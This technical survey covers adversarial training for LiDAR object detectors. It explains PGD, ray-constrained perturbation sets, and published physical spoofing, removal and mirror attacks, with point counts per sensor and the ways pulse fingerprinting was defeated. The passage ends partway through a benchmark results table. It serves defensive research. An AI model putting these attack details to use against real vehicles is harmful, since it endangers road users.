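# Adversarial robustness training for LiDAR and point-cloud perception

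## How LiDAR detectors work and what adversarial training is

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. Many self-driving cars carry one or more LiDAR sensors. Each scan produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that mark where the laser met a surface, often with an intensity value for each point. Two kinds of neural network process these clouds. An object classifier labels a single object, while a 3D detector finds the objects in a whole scene and returns labelled 3D boxes with confidence scores, which the car's tracking and planning software then uses. An attacker can cause errors in both by moving, adding or deleting points, or by putting a deceptive object on the road. Adversarial training, the main method of hardening a network against these attacks, trains it on inputs that an attack has altered, usually mixed with clean ones.

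### From laser pulses to points

Most automotive LiDARs send out short pulses and time the echo. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the range to the reflecting surface, leaving aside a correction for air that is close to 1, as

$$r = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light and Δt the delay between sending and receiving. The 2 is there because the light travels out and back. An echo from 50 metres arrives after about 333 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond displaces the point by 15 centimetres.

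A LiDAR sensor gets distance from timing and direction from its scanning system, which steers the beam through a series of horizontal and vertical angles, often by spinning the sensor or tilting a small mirror. In *Geometric Model and Calibration Method for a Solid-State LiDAR*, García-Gómez, Royo and colleagues (2020) calculate each point's coordinates by multiplying half the flight time by the speed of light and by a unit vector in the scanning direction. Because timing determines only the distance along a known ray, false timing can move a point nearer or farther along that ray but not sideways, which is one of the physical limits on an attacker.

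A LiDAR sensor with m beams that fires n times per scan produces an m-by-n grid called a "range image" (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022, *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*). Software then converts each entry to x, y and z coordinates, which gives a list of points called a point cloud. The order of the points carries no meaning, so a network should give the same answer for all 1,000! possible orderings of a thousand points. The cloud is also sparse, because echoes come only from surfaces that the beam can reach. Most of the volume around the car contains no points, either because it is empty or because something blocks the beam.

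The point cloud also gets sparser with distance, because beams leave the sensor at roughly fixed angles and spread apart as they travel. A hypothetical scanner with 0.2 degrees between neighbouring measurements horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically would land about 970 beams on the rear of a car 1.6 metres wide and 1.5 metres high at 10 metres, but only about 39 at 50 metres, since the count falls with the square of the distance. If each beam returned one point, altering twenty points would affect about 2% of the near car's points and about half of the far car's. The echoes also weaken with distance. In the power equation that Li and Ibanez-Guzman give, received power falls with the square of the range and rises with the reflectance of the surface, and an eye-safety standard limits how far a manufacturer can compensate with a stronger laser. A dark, distant car may therefore return even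 fewer points than the geometry allows.

### What three networks keep and discard

*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network design that can classify an object, such as a parked car, once an earlier step has cut the object's points out of the scan. Standard preparation then scales the object to fit a unit sphere, which discards its position and true size. The same small network processes each point separately and turns its coordinates into K numbers, called features. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the points, so the order of the points does not affect the result. A few final layers turn these K values into a score for each class.

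Qi and colleagues proved that, with max pooling, a "critical set" of at most K points determines the network's output. Deleting other points doesn't change the output, nor does adding points that exceed none of the current maxima. They used this to explain why the network tolerates noise and missing data. The result is less reassuring for security, because it covers only corruption that leaves the critical points intact, and an attacker would target those points. The bound is also loose. One of their architectures has a K of 1,024, and the usual input is 1,024 points, so the bound allows every point to be critical, although their visualisations show the critical points tracing a sparser skeleton of the object.

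A detector has to locate a car as well as identify it, and a full scan is too large and too sparse for most designs to process point by point. PointPillars, by Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018), divides the ground into squares 0.16 metres wide and groups the points above each square into a "pillar". For cars, the grid covers about 70 by 80 metres, or 220,000 pillars, of which a scan typically fills 6,000 to 9,000. The detector first discards points outside the grid. It then represents each remaining point with nine values: its coordinates and reflectance, its offset from the mean of the points in its pillar, and its horizontal offset from the pillar's centre. The detector accepts at most 12,000 pillars and 100 points per pillar, and keeps a random sample if a scan exceeds either limit.

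A simplified PointNet then reduces each pillar to 64 numbers by max pooling. Most of the vertical detail is lost at this step, because the later layers receive only those 64 numbers. The detector puts each pillar's numbers back at its position on the ground to form an image-like grid, which an ordinary 2D convolutional network processes. The last stage takes preset boxes, called anchors, and predicts a class probability for each, along with corrections to its position, size and heading. When two boxes overlap heavily, the detector discards the one with the lower score.

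Lang and colleagues train the detector on a weighted sum of three losses, with weight 2 on box position and size (localisation), 1 on class and 0.2 on heading direction. An attack can target any of these losses. Raising the classification loss can make the detector miss a car or report one that isn't there, while raising the localisation loss shifts or resizes the car's predicted box.

*Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) presents CenterPoint, a detector with a pillar version and a voxel version. The voxel version divides space into small boxes, called voxels, that split height as well as ground area. On one benchmark, each voxel measures 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.15 metres. The network extracts features from the points in each voxel and pools them, so the main layers receive only the pooled values and not the individual points. After 3D convolutions, the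 detector flattens the grid into an overhead map, which removes height as a separate dimension.

On this map, CenterPoint produces one heatmap per class and treats each local peak as an object's centre, with the peak's value as the confidence score. Separate outputs restore some of what the earlier steps removed: the centre's position within its map cell, its height above ground, and the object's size, heading and velocity. A second stage samples the map at the predicted centre and at the midpoint of each of the box's four sides, then adjusts the box and its score.

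Sorting points into cells affects attacks as well as speed. Moving a point within its voxel changes the features gradually, but moving it into the next voxel can make them jump. The gradient (the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest) does not capture that jump, so attacks that follow gradients can miss damaging changes when used against a voxel or pillar detector.

### Datasets and the standard score

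Four datasets recur in this research:

- ModelNet40 holds 12,311 computer-aided design models in 40 categories, 9,843 of them for training, and researchers usually sample 1,024 points from the surface of each.
- KITTI, recorded in Germany by day and in good weather, provides 7,481 training and 7,518 test samples of LiDAR and camera data, with labels only for objects that the camera could see.
- nuScenes consists of 1,000 driving sequences of about 20 seconds from Singapore and the United States, recorded with a 32-beam LiDAR that yields about 30,000 points per frame.
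- The Waymo Open Dataset has 798 training and 202 validation sequences from the United States, recorded with a 64-beam LiDAR that yields about 180,000 points every tenth of a second.

Unlike the other three datasets, ModelNet40 has points spread evenly over all sides of clean shapes. A road scan shows only the near side of an object, and its points become sparser with distance. A classifier trained for robustness on ModelNet40 has therefore never been trained on the kind of data a LiDAR detector receives.

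The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision summarises the trade as the area under a curve,

$$AP = \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')\,dr$$

where p(r′) is the precision at recall r′, and mAP is the mean over object classes.

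Datasets define a match differently. KITTI and Waymo require the predicted and true boxes to overlap by a set fraction of their combined volume, which Waymo sets at 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. nuScenes instead uses the distance between the two centres on the ground and averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. mAP scores from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. Mao and colleagues also object that mAP can penalise missing a distant object about as much as missing one directly ahead, though the second is much more dangerous. An attack that lowers mAP only slightly can therefore still cause a serious failure on the road.

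### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst loss an attacker can cause in place of the loss on the clean input. Let x be a point cloud, y its correct label or boxes, and L the loss. The feasible set F(x) contains every altered cloud that a stated attacker could physically produce from x. The problem is then

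$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in F(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

with the expectation taken over the data. Mądry and colleagues write the altered input as x plus a bounded change, which suits images and moved points; the version with F(x) also covers clouds that have gained or lost points. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training against it. If the loss is small on every member of F(x), no attack in the set works on that scan.

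That is a strong guarantee, and it depends on finding the true maximum, which is hard because the loss of a deep network has many local peaks. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{F(x)}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

in which α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient component, and Π returns the result to the nearest point of the feasible set. (The name says "descent", but the attack climbs the loss.)

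Take an attacker who can shift every coordinate by at most 5 centimetres, a simplification that ignores the ray geometry. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of scans with their labels, and move each point to a random position within its 5-centimetre limit.
2. Hold the network's parameters fixed and compute how the loss changes with each coordinate.
3. Move every coordinate by, say, 1 centimetre in the direction that raises the loss. A coordinate that began the scan at 20.00 metres and now stands at 20.02 goes to 20.03 if its gradient is positive.
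4. Project: anything beyond 20.05 metres comes back to 20.05.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then compute the gradient with respect to the parameters at the attacked scans and update the network once.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from images of handwritten digits and small photographs. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) point out a difficulty specific to point clouds. Max pooling sends the gradient for each feature back to a single point, so the other points contribute nothing to learning that feature.

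Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Sun and colleagues note that training time grows linearly with the number of steps. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean scans. The network must give the same answer across a neighbourhood of each scan, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only handle clean inputs.

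### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly, as in the training step above. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and treats partial knowledge of the model as a grey area between the two. Black-box attackers can query the model many times and keep the changes that help, or they can build the attack on their own model and hope it transfers to the target.

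An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, so a white-box attack that ignores the defence is not adaptive. DUP-Net, a defence for object classifiers, filters out points that lie unusually far from their neighbours and then adds new points to fill in the cloud. An attack designed against the classifier alone tends to produce stray points, which the filter removes. Sun and colleagues made their attack adaptive by running the filter at each step and passing the gradient through the points that remained. Testing a defence only against non-adaptive attacks gives little evidence that it is robust.

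### Four kinds of attack

Point perturbation moves existing points without adding or removing any. Its size is easy to state, for example as the largest distance any point moves.

Point attachment adds points to the scene. A few points near a real car may change the class the detector assigns to it or distort its bounding box. A larger group on an empty stretch of road can make the detector report a phantom object, one that isn't there. The attacker creates a phantom object by spoofing, which means interfering with the LiDAR's measurement so that it reports false points or loses real ones.

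The second effect of spoofing, lost points, falls under point detachment, in which the attacker deletes returns, typically so that the detector misses a car or a pedestrian. The PGD update cannot handle deletion without modification because it changes the input in small steps, and a point is either present or absent.

An attacker can also place a deceptive real object in the scene, perhaps on the roof of a car, whose shape causes the detector to make errors. The LiDAR measures the object correctly, so checking for faulty returns would not reveal the attack. The attacker chooses the shape, and where the laser rays hit it determines the points.

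The usual measures of an attack's size do not work for every kind of attack. A norm compares two clouds point by point, so both must have the same number of points. For attacks that add or delete points, Naderi and Bajić list two substitutes based on the gap between each point and its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. The Hausdorff distance is the largest such gap, and the Chamfer distance is the sum of the gaps. Both measure how similar two clouds are, but not whether someone at a roadside could turn one into the other.

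## Deciding which changes to a point cloud are physically possible

Adversarial training searches the feasible set F(x) for the altered cloud with the highest loss, so the defender has to write that set down before training starts. The simplest choice is a norm ball, which lets every point move up to a distance ε in any direction:

$$F_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,x' : \lVert x'_i - x_i\rVert \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every point } i\,\}$$

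*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes point perturbation in similar terms. Each point gets its own three-dimensional shift, and the attack balances the errors it causes against a penalty on the size of the shifts. This formulation doesn't model the sensor, so a 5-centimetre ball around a point cloud contains clouds that no LiDAR could output. The ball also excludes most phantom cars, because creating one requires moving many points by several metres.

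### Moving a point along its ray

Because false timing changes a point's distance but not its direction, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, let a spoofed point move only along its ray in their model of the attack. The same rule turns any free shift δ into a possible one. If x is the point and s is the sensor's position, then projecting the shift onto the ray gives

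$$\delta_{\text{ray}} = (\delta\cdot u)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{x-s}{\lVert x-s\rVert}$$

The dot product δ·u is the length of the shift along the ray. The projection discards any sideways movement. Some datasets store points relative to the vehicle instead of the sensor, so the sensor position s is not zero, and leaving it out gives every ray a slightly wrong direction.

For a point at (20, 0, 0) metres and a sensor at the origin, the ray direction u is (1, 0, 0). If PGD shifts the point by (3, 4, 0) centimetres, a distance of 5 centimetres, the projection keeps the 3 centimetres along the ray and removes the 4 centimetres of sideways movement. The result depends on the point's direction from the sensor. For two other points that are also 20 metres away, the projection keeps the whole shift at (12, 16, 0) metres, where it lies exactly along the ray, and removes all of it at (16, −12, 0) metres,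 where it is perpendicular to the ray.

The lost 4 centimetres are large compared with the spacing between rays. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that simulates spoofing on scans from the Waymo dataset, gives that sensor's horizontal step as 0.1358 degrees. At 20 metres, neighbouring rays are about 4.7 centimetres apart, so a free 5-centimetre sideways shift moves a point to the next ray, which already has a return. At 50 metres, the spacing is about 12 centimetres, and the same shift leaves the point between rays, where the sensor took no measurement.

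The code is cleaner if the attack has one variable per point, the range r, and keeps the point's unit direction vector u fixed. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to r is u·∇L, where ∇L is the usual gradient over x, y and z. PGD then steps each range up or down and clips it to within ε of its original value.

Projecting the gradient onto the laser ray before taking its sign gives the correct direction in which to move the point. The standard PGD update takes the sign of each coordinate's gradient separately, and projecting those signs onto the ray can move the point the wrong way. Suppose u, the unit vector along the ray away from the sensor, is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the gradient is (−5, 1, 0). Their dot product is −2.2, so moving the point towards the sensor raises the loss. But the separate signs are (−1, 1, 0), and their dot product with u is +0.2, which moves the point away from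 the sensor and lowers the loss.

### Inserting points by ray-casting

Rays also limit how an attacker can add points. Hau, Co and colleagues (2021), in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, note that the LiDARs on autonomous vehicles by default record only the strongest return in each direction, so a spoofed point replaces a real one. An attacker who adds 200 points in front of a wall also deletes up to 200 points from the wall.

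Ray-casting enforces this in simulation. Zhang and colleagues use it to insert phantom vehicles, with points copied from real ones, as follows:

1. Convert every real and spoofed point to a range, an azimuth (horizontal angle) and an elevation, and sort the points into a grid of 2,651 azimuth steps by 64 beams. Each cell of the grid is one ray.
2. If the spoofed point is the nearest on its ray, keep it and delete the real returns behind it. In 1% of cases, keep the closest of those returns as well, since some sensors record a second echo.
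3. If the spoofed point lies between two real returns, keep the nearer one and delete everything beyond the spoofed point.
4. If the spoofed point lies behind all the real returns, discard it.

On a ray that ends at a wall 30 metres away, a spoofed point at 18 metres replaces the wall's point, and a spoofed point at 35 metres disappears. Without these rules, the point cloud would still contain points from the road and parked cars behind a phantom object. A detector could learn to reject phantoms using those points alone, and would then fail against real spoofing, where those points are missing.

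The fourth rule is questionable, though, because it treats the spoofed point as part of a solid object, while the sensor receives a pulse of light from the attacker's laser. If the sensor keeps the strongest return, a bright pulse that arrives after the true echo can replace it and put the point behind the real surface. The object removal attack that Hau and colleagues simulated depends on this. A defender should therefore base the rule on the sensor's return mode, keeping the nearest return if the sensor reports the first echo and the brightest if it reports the strongest.

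### Limits on number, width, precision and time

A spoofing attacker reaches only some of the rays. Let r_i be the true range on ray i, r′_i the range that the sensor reports under attack, and φ_i the ray's azimuth. Let A be the set of rays on which the two ranges differ. An attacker who can alter at most N rays inside a window of width W, centred on azimuth φ₀, has the feasible set

$$F_{N,W}(x) = \{\,r' : |A| \le N,\ \ |\varphi_i-\varphi_0| \le W/2 \ \text{ for every } i \in A\,\}$$

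where each altered r′_i lies within the sensor's working range or is missing altogether.

The width W restricts an attacker less as distance increases. A car 1.8 metres wide spans 14.7 degrees at 7 metres, so an attacker with a 10-degree window cannot cover it. At about 10.3 metres or more, the whole car fits within the window. Early experiments ran into this limit. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), a real vehicle about 7 metres ahead produced far more points over a much wider angle than the spoofer could. Replaying the spoofed points without optimising them never produced an obstacle in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues estimate that spoofing a realistic car just ahead requires about 2,000 points across 15 degrees.

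On the older sensors that Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured, an attack removed almost every point at the centre of the window and progressively fewer towards its sides. A set with a different probability of success at each azimuth describes this better than one with a sharp cut-off at the window's edges.

Nor can an attacker place points exactly. On the Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-beam rotating LiDAR from 2016, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured an error of about 10 centimetres for individual points within a frame. A second error, of about 35 centimetres, moved the whole pattern back and forth between frames. At 15 centimetres per nanosecond, these correspond to timing errors of roughly 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds. Their model of a spoofed point is

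$$x'_i = x_i + (\delta^{\text{rand}}_i + \delta^{\text{inner}}_i + \delta^{\text{inter}})\,u_i$$

x_i is the position the attacker wants. The inner error is drawn separately for each point, the inter error is drawn once for the whole pattern, and the rand term describes the random firing times of some newer sensors. All three errors act along the ray. An earlier model added errors along the car's forward, left and upward axes, which takes points off their rays. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that this earlier model overestimated the errors and generally made attacks look less successful than they are.

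During training, the attack should therefore choose the intended positions and then average the loss over several random draws of the positioning errors. Otherwise it may find patterns that work only with millimetre precision, and training would use attacks that nobody can carry out.

The final limit is the attack's duration, which matters for detectors that combine several frames. Zhang and colleagues let each attack run for 32 frames, or about 3.2 seconds at ten frames per second. Attacks can last longer, since Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues hid five real vehicles from Apollo's detector for over 10 seconds in a physical test.

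A phantom can also move. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) attacked the software a vehicle uses to locate itself. In simulation, the attack moved a false wall between 1 and 50 metres from the sensor in five-second cycles, or about 10 metres per second, an ordinary speed for a car in a city. A multi-frame feasible set should therefore include phantoms that stand still, travel with the victim, or smoothly approach or recede. It should also include attacks that fail in some frames, since a spoofer aiming at a moving car sometimes misses.

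### What spoofers have achieved

Values for N and W have to come from measurements, which have changed quickly. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports at most 200 spoofed points on a VLP-16. Zhang and colleagues give 140 for the same work, which is a reason to take budgets from the original source. Hau and colleagues also assumed 200 points, within 10 degrees. PLA-LiDAR, a laser attack published in 2023, raised the number to 4,200 per scan. *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, by Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, reports that PLA-LiDAR's road trials used two cars 5 to 15 metres apart, both moving at about 5 km/h. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes attacks that use electromagnetic interference, which Zhang and colleagues say injected 16,000 points.

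Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues published the broadest comparison, covering nine LiDARs, at the NDSS security conference in 2024. Earlier researchers had tested spoofing almost entirely on the VLP-16. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported attacks from as far as 110 metres away on a car travelling at 60 km/h. The fastest target in earlier physical work had moved at 5 km/h.

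| Year | Source | Sensor | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | VLP-16, first generation | 60 | – |
| 2020 | *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | VLP-16, first generation | 200 | – |
| 2023 | PLA-LiDAR | Rotating sensors, including the VLP-16 | 4,200 | Hides objects; no count |
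| 2024 | *PhantomLiDAR* | Commercial LiDARs, by electromagnetic interference | 16,000 | – |
| 2024 | Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues | VLP-16, first generation | 6,514 in a chosen pattern, across 84°, from 10 m outdoors | 6,621 |
| 2024 | Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues | Helios and Horizon, new generation, random firing times | 3,203 and 19,182, at uncontrolled ranges | About 4,100 and 19,200 |
| 2024 | Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues | XT32, new generation, pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |
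| 2025 | Sato, Suzuki and colleagues | New generation, pulse fingerprinting | – | At least 96% of points within 20° by 16° |
| 2025 | Sato, Suzuki and colleagues | Car at 60 km/h | At least 1,000 | – |

The 6,514 points injected into the VLP-16's point cloud formed a shape chosen by the attacker, while the 19,182 injected into the Horizon's landed at random distances. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured injection on seven sensors, and only the VLP-16 let the attacker choose the pattern. Nearly all earlier attack research assumed that attackers could do this, so its results may not carry over to a car with a newer LiDAR.

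Removal needs much less control, and it works over a wide angle. Zhang and colleagues cite figures from the 2025 work showing that the attack removes 97% of points in a 10-degree window, 100% in a 20-degree window and 90% in a 60-degree window.

### What sensor countermeasures prevent

*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists four changes to the sensor that researchers proposed in 2017: several sensors with overlapping views, a narrower receiving angle, pulses in random directions and pulses with random waveforms. Newer LiDARs have related features, but manufacturers added them mainly to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another.

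Timing randomisation varies the interval between laser pulses. To put a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to know when the sensor will fire next, and a random interval makes that unpredictable. How much this helps depends on the amount of randomness. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured the resulting range error on the Helios and found a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, which would leave many of a phantom's points within a car's length of where the attacker intended. The error on the Horizon is spread evenly over 45 metres in either direction.

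They then simulated injected vehicles up to 14 metres ahead of the car, and counted an attack as successful if any reported box overlapped the vehicle. Without timing randomisation, the attacks succeeded 80 to 100% of the time against five detectors trained on KITTI. With it, the average success rate fell to between 16 and 34%. But the training data mattered a great deal, and a PointPillars detector trained on nuScenes reported the phantom vehicle every time, at every level of randomisation. That detector also recognised a vehicle from as few as ten points, perhaps because nuScenes scans are sparse. A defender therefore can't leave scattered phantom points out of the feasible set just because the sensor randomises its timing.

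Randomising the timing of a sensor's pulses does little to stop an attacker from removing points. An attacker who sends pulses faster than the sensor fires will hit every measurement in the window without predicting any of them, and each real point then moves to a random distance or disappears. The Ouster OS1-32, which has random timing, lost only 28 points, but this is weak evidence of protection because the researchers had no laser at its unusual wavelength.

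Pulse fingerprinting lets a LiDAR check whether an echo comes from its own pulse. The Hesai XT32 appears to send its pulses in pairs and accept only echoes with the right interval between them. In the 2024 measurements, this limited an attacker to about a hundred points, which reduced the success of removal by 63% on average and the success of injection by only 3%. This is probably because a hundred points scattered over the shape of a car are enough for many detectors to report one, while removing a hundred points from a real car usually leaves enough to detect it.

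Fingerprinting did not protect against removal for long. A sensor has to tolerate small timing errors in its own echoes, so if an attacker's pulses are close enough together, some will match the expected interval by chance. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used this to remove at least 96% of the points inside the window on three commercial LiDARs with fingerprinting. A longer, less guessable fingerprint would need more pulses per measurement, but doubling the pulses doubles the laser power, which eye-safety limits restrict.

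*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) tries to reconstruct the scene from the full waveform, the record of received light from which the sensor normally extracts its points. It uses the waveform because a high-frequency removal attack leaves the points in the affected region close to random noise, with the shape of the scene lost. Nagata and colleagues object to an earlier waveform-based defence on the grounds that most commercial LiDARs don't give access to this data, and the same objection applies here. So for most cars on sale, removal belongs in the feasible set whatever the sensor's security features.

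### Mirrors

An attacker can also deceive a LiDAR without sending any light. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, studied flat mirrors placed beside the road. A mirror reflects a beam that arrives in direction v into the direction

$$v' = v - 2\,(v\cdot n)\,n$$

where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. If the reflected beam never comes back, the sensor records nothing on that ray, and whatever stood behind the mirror is missing from the cloud. If the beam hits another object and returns by way of the mirror, the sensor assumes a straight path and reports the distance

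$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

which is the distance from the LiDAR to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the object. With the mirror 10 metres away and the object 4 metres from the mirror, a false point appears 14 metres out along the original ray. The object can even be the victim's own side panel, in which case the car detects a reflection of itself.

These false points obey the ray constraint, but their other constraints are different. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting offer no protection, because the sensor receives its own pulse with the right timing and interval. Only the mirror's area limits the number of false points. One mirror in the study measured about 60 by 40 centimetres. Facing the sensor at 10 metres, it would cover about 3.4 degrees horizontally, or 25 of Waymo's horizontal steps.

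An attacker using a mirror can't choose each range separately. The mirror's position, size and tilt determine every altered point at once, and a phantom always appears behind the mirror. An attack used in training can therefore search over these few numbers and trace the rays, which is a far smaller problem than searching over thousands of separate ranges.

Yahia and colleagues tested the attacks with a roof-mounted LiDAR on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The false points led to false detections and unsafe decisions such as emergency braking.

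### How wide to draw the set

Robust training tends to lower accuracy on clean scans, and including impossible clouds makes the network meet extra demands for no benefit. PGD also returns only the worst cloud it finds, so if sideways shifts across voxel boundaries do the most damage, the network will train mostly on those and seldom on the range changes that an attacker could produce. A fair experiment to measure the lost accuracy would train the same detector twice, once with the norm ball and once with the ray constraint, and attack both versions with physically possible clouds.

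A narrow set, by contrast, goes out of date. A budget of 200 points within 10 degrees was reasonable in 2020, but four years later the published figure for the same sensor was more than thirty times as many points across eight times the angle. Even recent work can lag behind. Zhang and colleagues inject 500 to 1,000 points in their hardest setting, although they cite attacks with 4,200 and 16,000. Their choice is defensible for a moving target, since the injection result at 60 km/h is stated only as at least 1,000 points, but it would be too low for a car waiting at a traffic light.

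Raising the budget too far can make the training targets contradictory. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues point out that an attacker with enough points can reproduce the returns of a real car without exploiting any weakness in the detector. If F(x) contains a cloud identical to a scan of a real car, the detector has to output "car" when the car is real and "nothing" when it isn't, and no choice of parameters can do both for the same input. A removal attack that leaves only noise creates the same conflict, because scans of an occupied road and an empty one can then look alike.

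Such attacks belong in the test set, where they show how far a LiDAR-only detector can be trusted, but adversarial training cannot defend against them. The detector needs information from another source, such as a camera or earlier frames.

A defender would probably do best to define several nested sets of possible changes for each sensor. The smallest would contain the changes researchers have demonstrated on that sensor at driving speed, and the next would allow for somewhat better attack hardware. The defender could train on the second set and rerun the tests on larger ones whenever someone publishes a stronger attack. A fleet with both VLP-16 and Helios sensors would need two versions, because attackers can produce chosen patterns on only one of them.

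Free perturbations within a small norm ball are only partly justified as a simple stand-in for range error, imperfect calibration and bad weather. Range error moves points along the ray, so the ray-constrained set already covers it. Calibration error is a better reason to allow free perturbations, since an error of 0.1 degrees in the beam's direction moves a point 3.5 centimetres sideways at 20 metres. But no attacker controls that error, so random noise represents it more faithfully than a worst-case search.

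Weather is the weakest part of the case, because rain mostly deletes points. In the model that Capraru and colleagues use, the power of a return from distance z in rain of R millimetres per hour is

$$P(z) = \frac{\rho}{z^2}\,\exp\!\left(-0.02\,R^{0.6}\,z\right)$$

where ρ is the reflectivity of the surface. At 20 metres, heavy rain of 30 millimetres per hour leaves about 5% of the power that the sensor would receive in dry air. Wet roads lose points too, because a film of water reflects the beam away like a mirror. Capraru and colleagues report that the number of ground points beyond 12 metres drops by more than 90% in heavy rain. Moving every point by a few centimetres reproduces none of this.

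Rain also changes how many points an attacker needs. A car 13 metres ahead returned about 100 points in rain of 10 millimetres per hour and about 50 at 40 millimetres per hour. Capraru and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-placed points in such thin scans could make a detector report a phantom vehicle with high confidence, although rain also shortens the distance from which an attacker can operate. A detector for wet climates should therefore train on attacks against scans thinned by rain, and its feasible set should include attacks that add few points as well as many.

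## Measuring how a detector behaves under spoofing

A defender should test the detector before any adversarial training, then run the same test on the trained version. This is fairly easy for spoofing, because a spoofer doesn't need to know the model. The altered scans depend only on the sensor and the scene, so a defender can generate them once and run every later detector on the same files. For attacks that follow a detector's gradients, the defender has to keep the attack procedure and rerun it after training, because a point cloud optimised against the old parameters is a weak test of the new ones.

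### What ATLAS simulates

ATLAS, the June 2026 benchmark whose ray-casting rules appear above, is a stored test of this kind. Zhang and colleagues altered the Waymo dataset's validation scans in twelve ways, producing more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. In each drive, blocks of 32 clean frames alternate with 32-frame attacks, which leaves room for three attacks.

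Six of the variants inject a phantom vehicle. The simulated attacker copies the returns of a real labelled vehicle, rotates them by up to 11 degrees, and places them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car and up to 3 metres to either side. The phantom has 100 to 200 points in the easy setting, 300 to 500 in the medium one and 500 to 1,000 in the hard one. In the "relative" variants, it stays at a fixed distance from the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the "global" variants, it stays at one place on the road, like a parked vehicle, and the car gets to 15 to 20 metres from it only in the last attacked frame.

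The other six variants hide a real vehicle. The attack tracks the vehicle from frame to frame and deletes points in a window 16 degrees high and 10 to 60 degrees wide, centred on the vehicle. The share of points deleted matches the measured rates given earlier for 10, 20 and 60 degrees, and is 99% at 30 degrees, 98% at 40 and 90% at 50. The attack fails to fire in some frames, with a probability that depends on the distance to the vehicle, and those frames do not count towards the score.

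That score is the attack success rate (ASR),

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attacked targets on which the intended error occurs}}{\text{all attacked targets}}$$

An injection succeeds if any predicted box overlaps the phantom's box by at least 0.7, Waymo's usual threshold for vehicles. A removal succeeds if no predicted box overlaps the hidden vehicle's box by that much.

Using an overlap threshold of 0.7 for both attacks probably makes the injection rates too low as a measure of danger and the removal rates too high. Suppose the detector outputs a box of the right size for a car 4.5 metres long, but places it too far forward. The overlap drops below 0.7 once the error exceeds about 0.8 metres. If the car is a phantom, ATLAS then records a failed attack, although the vehicle would probably brake for the box anyway. If the car is real, ATLAS records a successful removal, although the detector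 has found the car.

### Results for nine detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested five detectors that use a single scan and four that also use earlier frames. One of the single-scan detectors, LoGoNet, also uses camera images. The injection columns below show results for the hardest global setting.

| Detector | LiDAR frames | Clean mAP | mAP under injection | Injection ASR | Removal ASR, 20° | Removal ASR, 60° |
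|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LoGoNet | 1, plus cameras | 68.6 | 67.9 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
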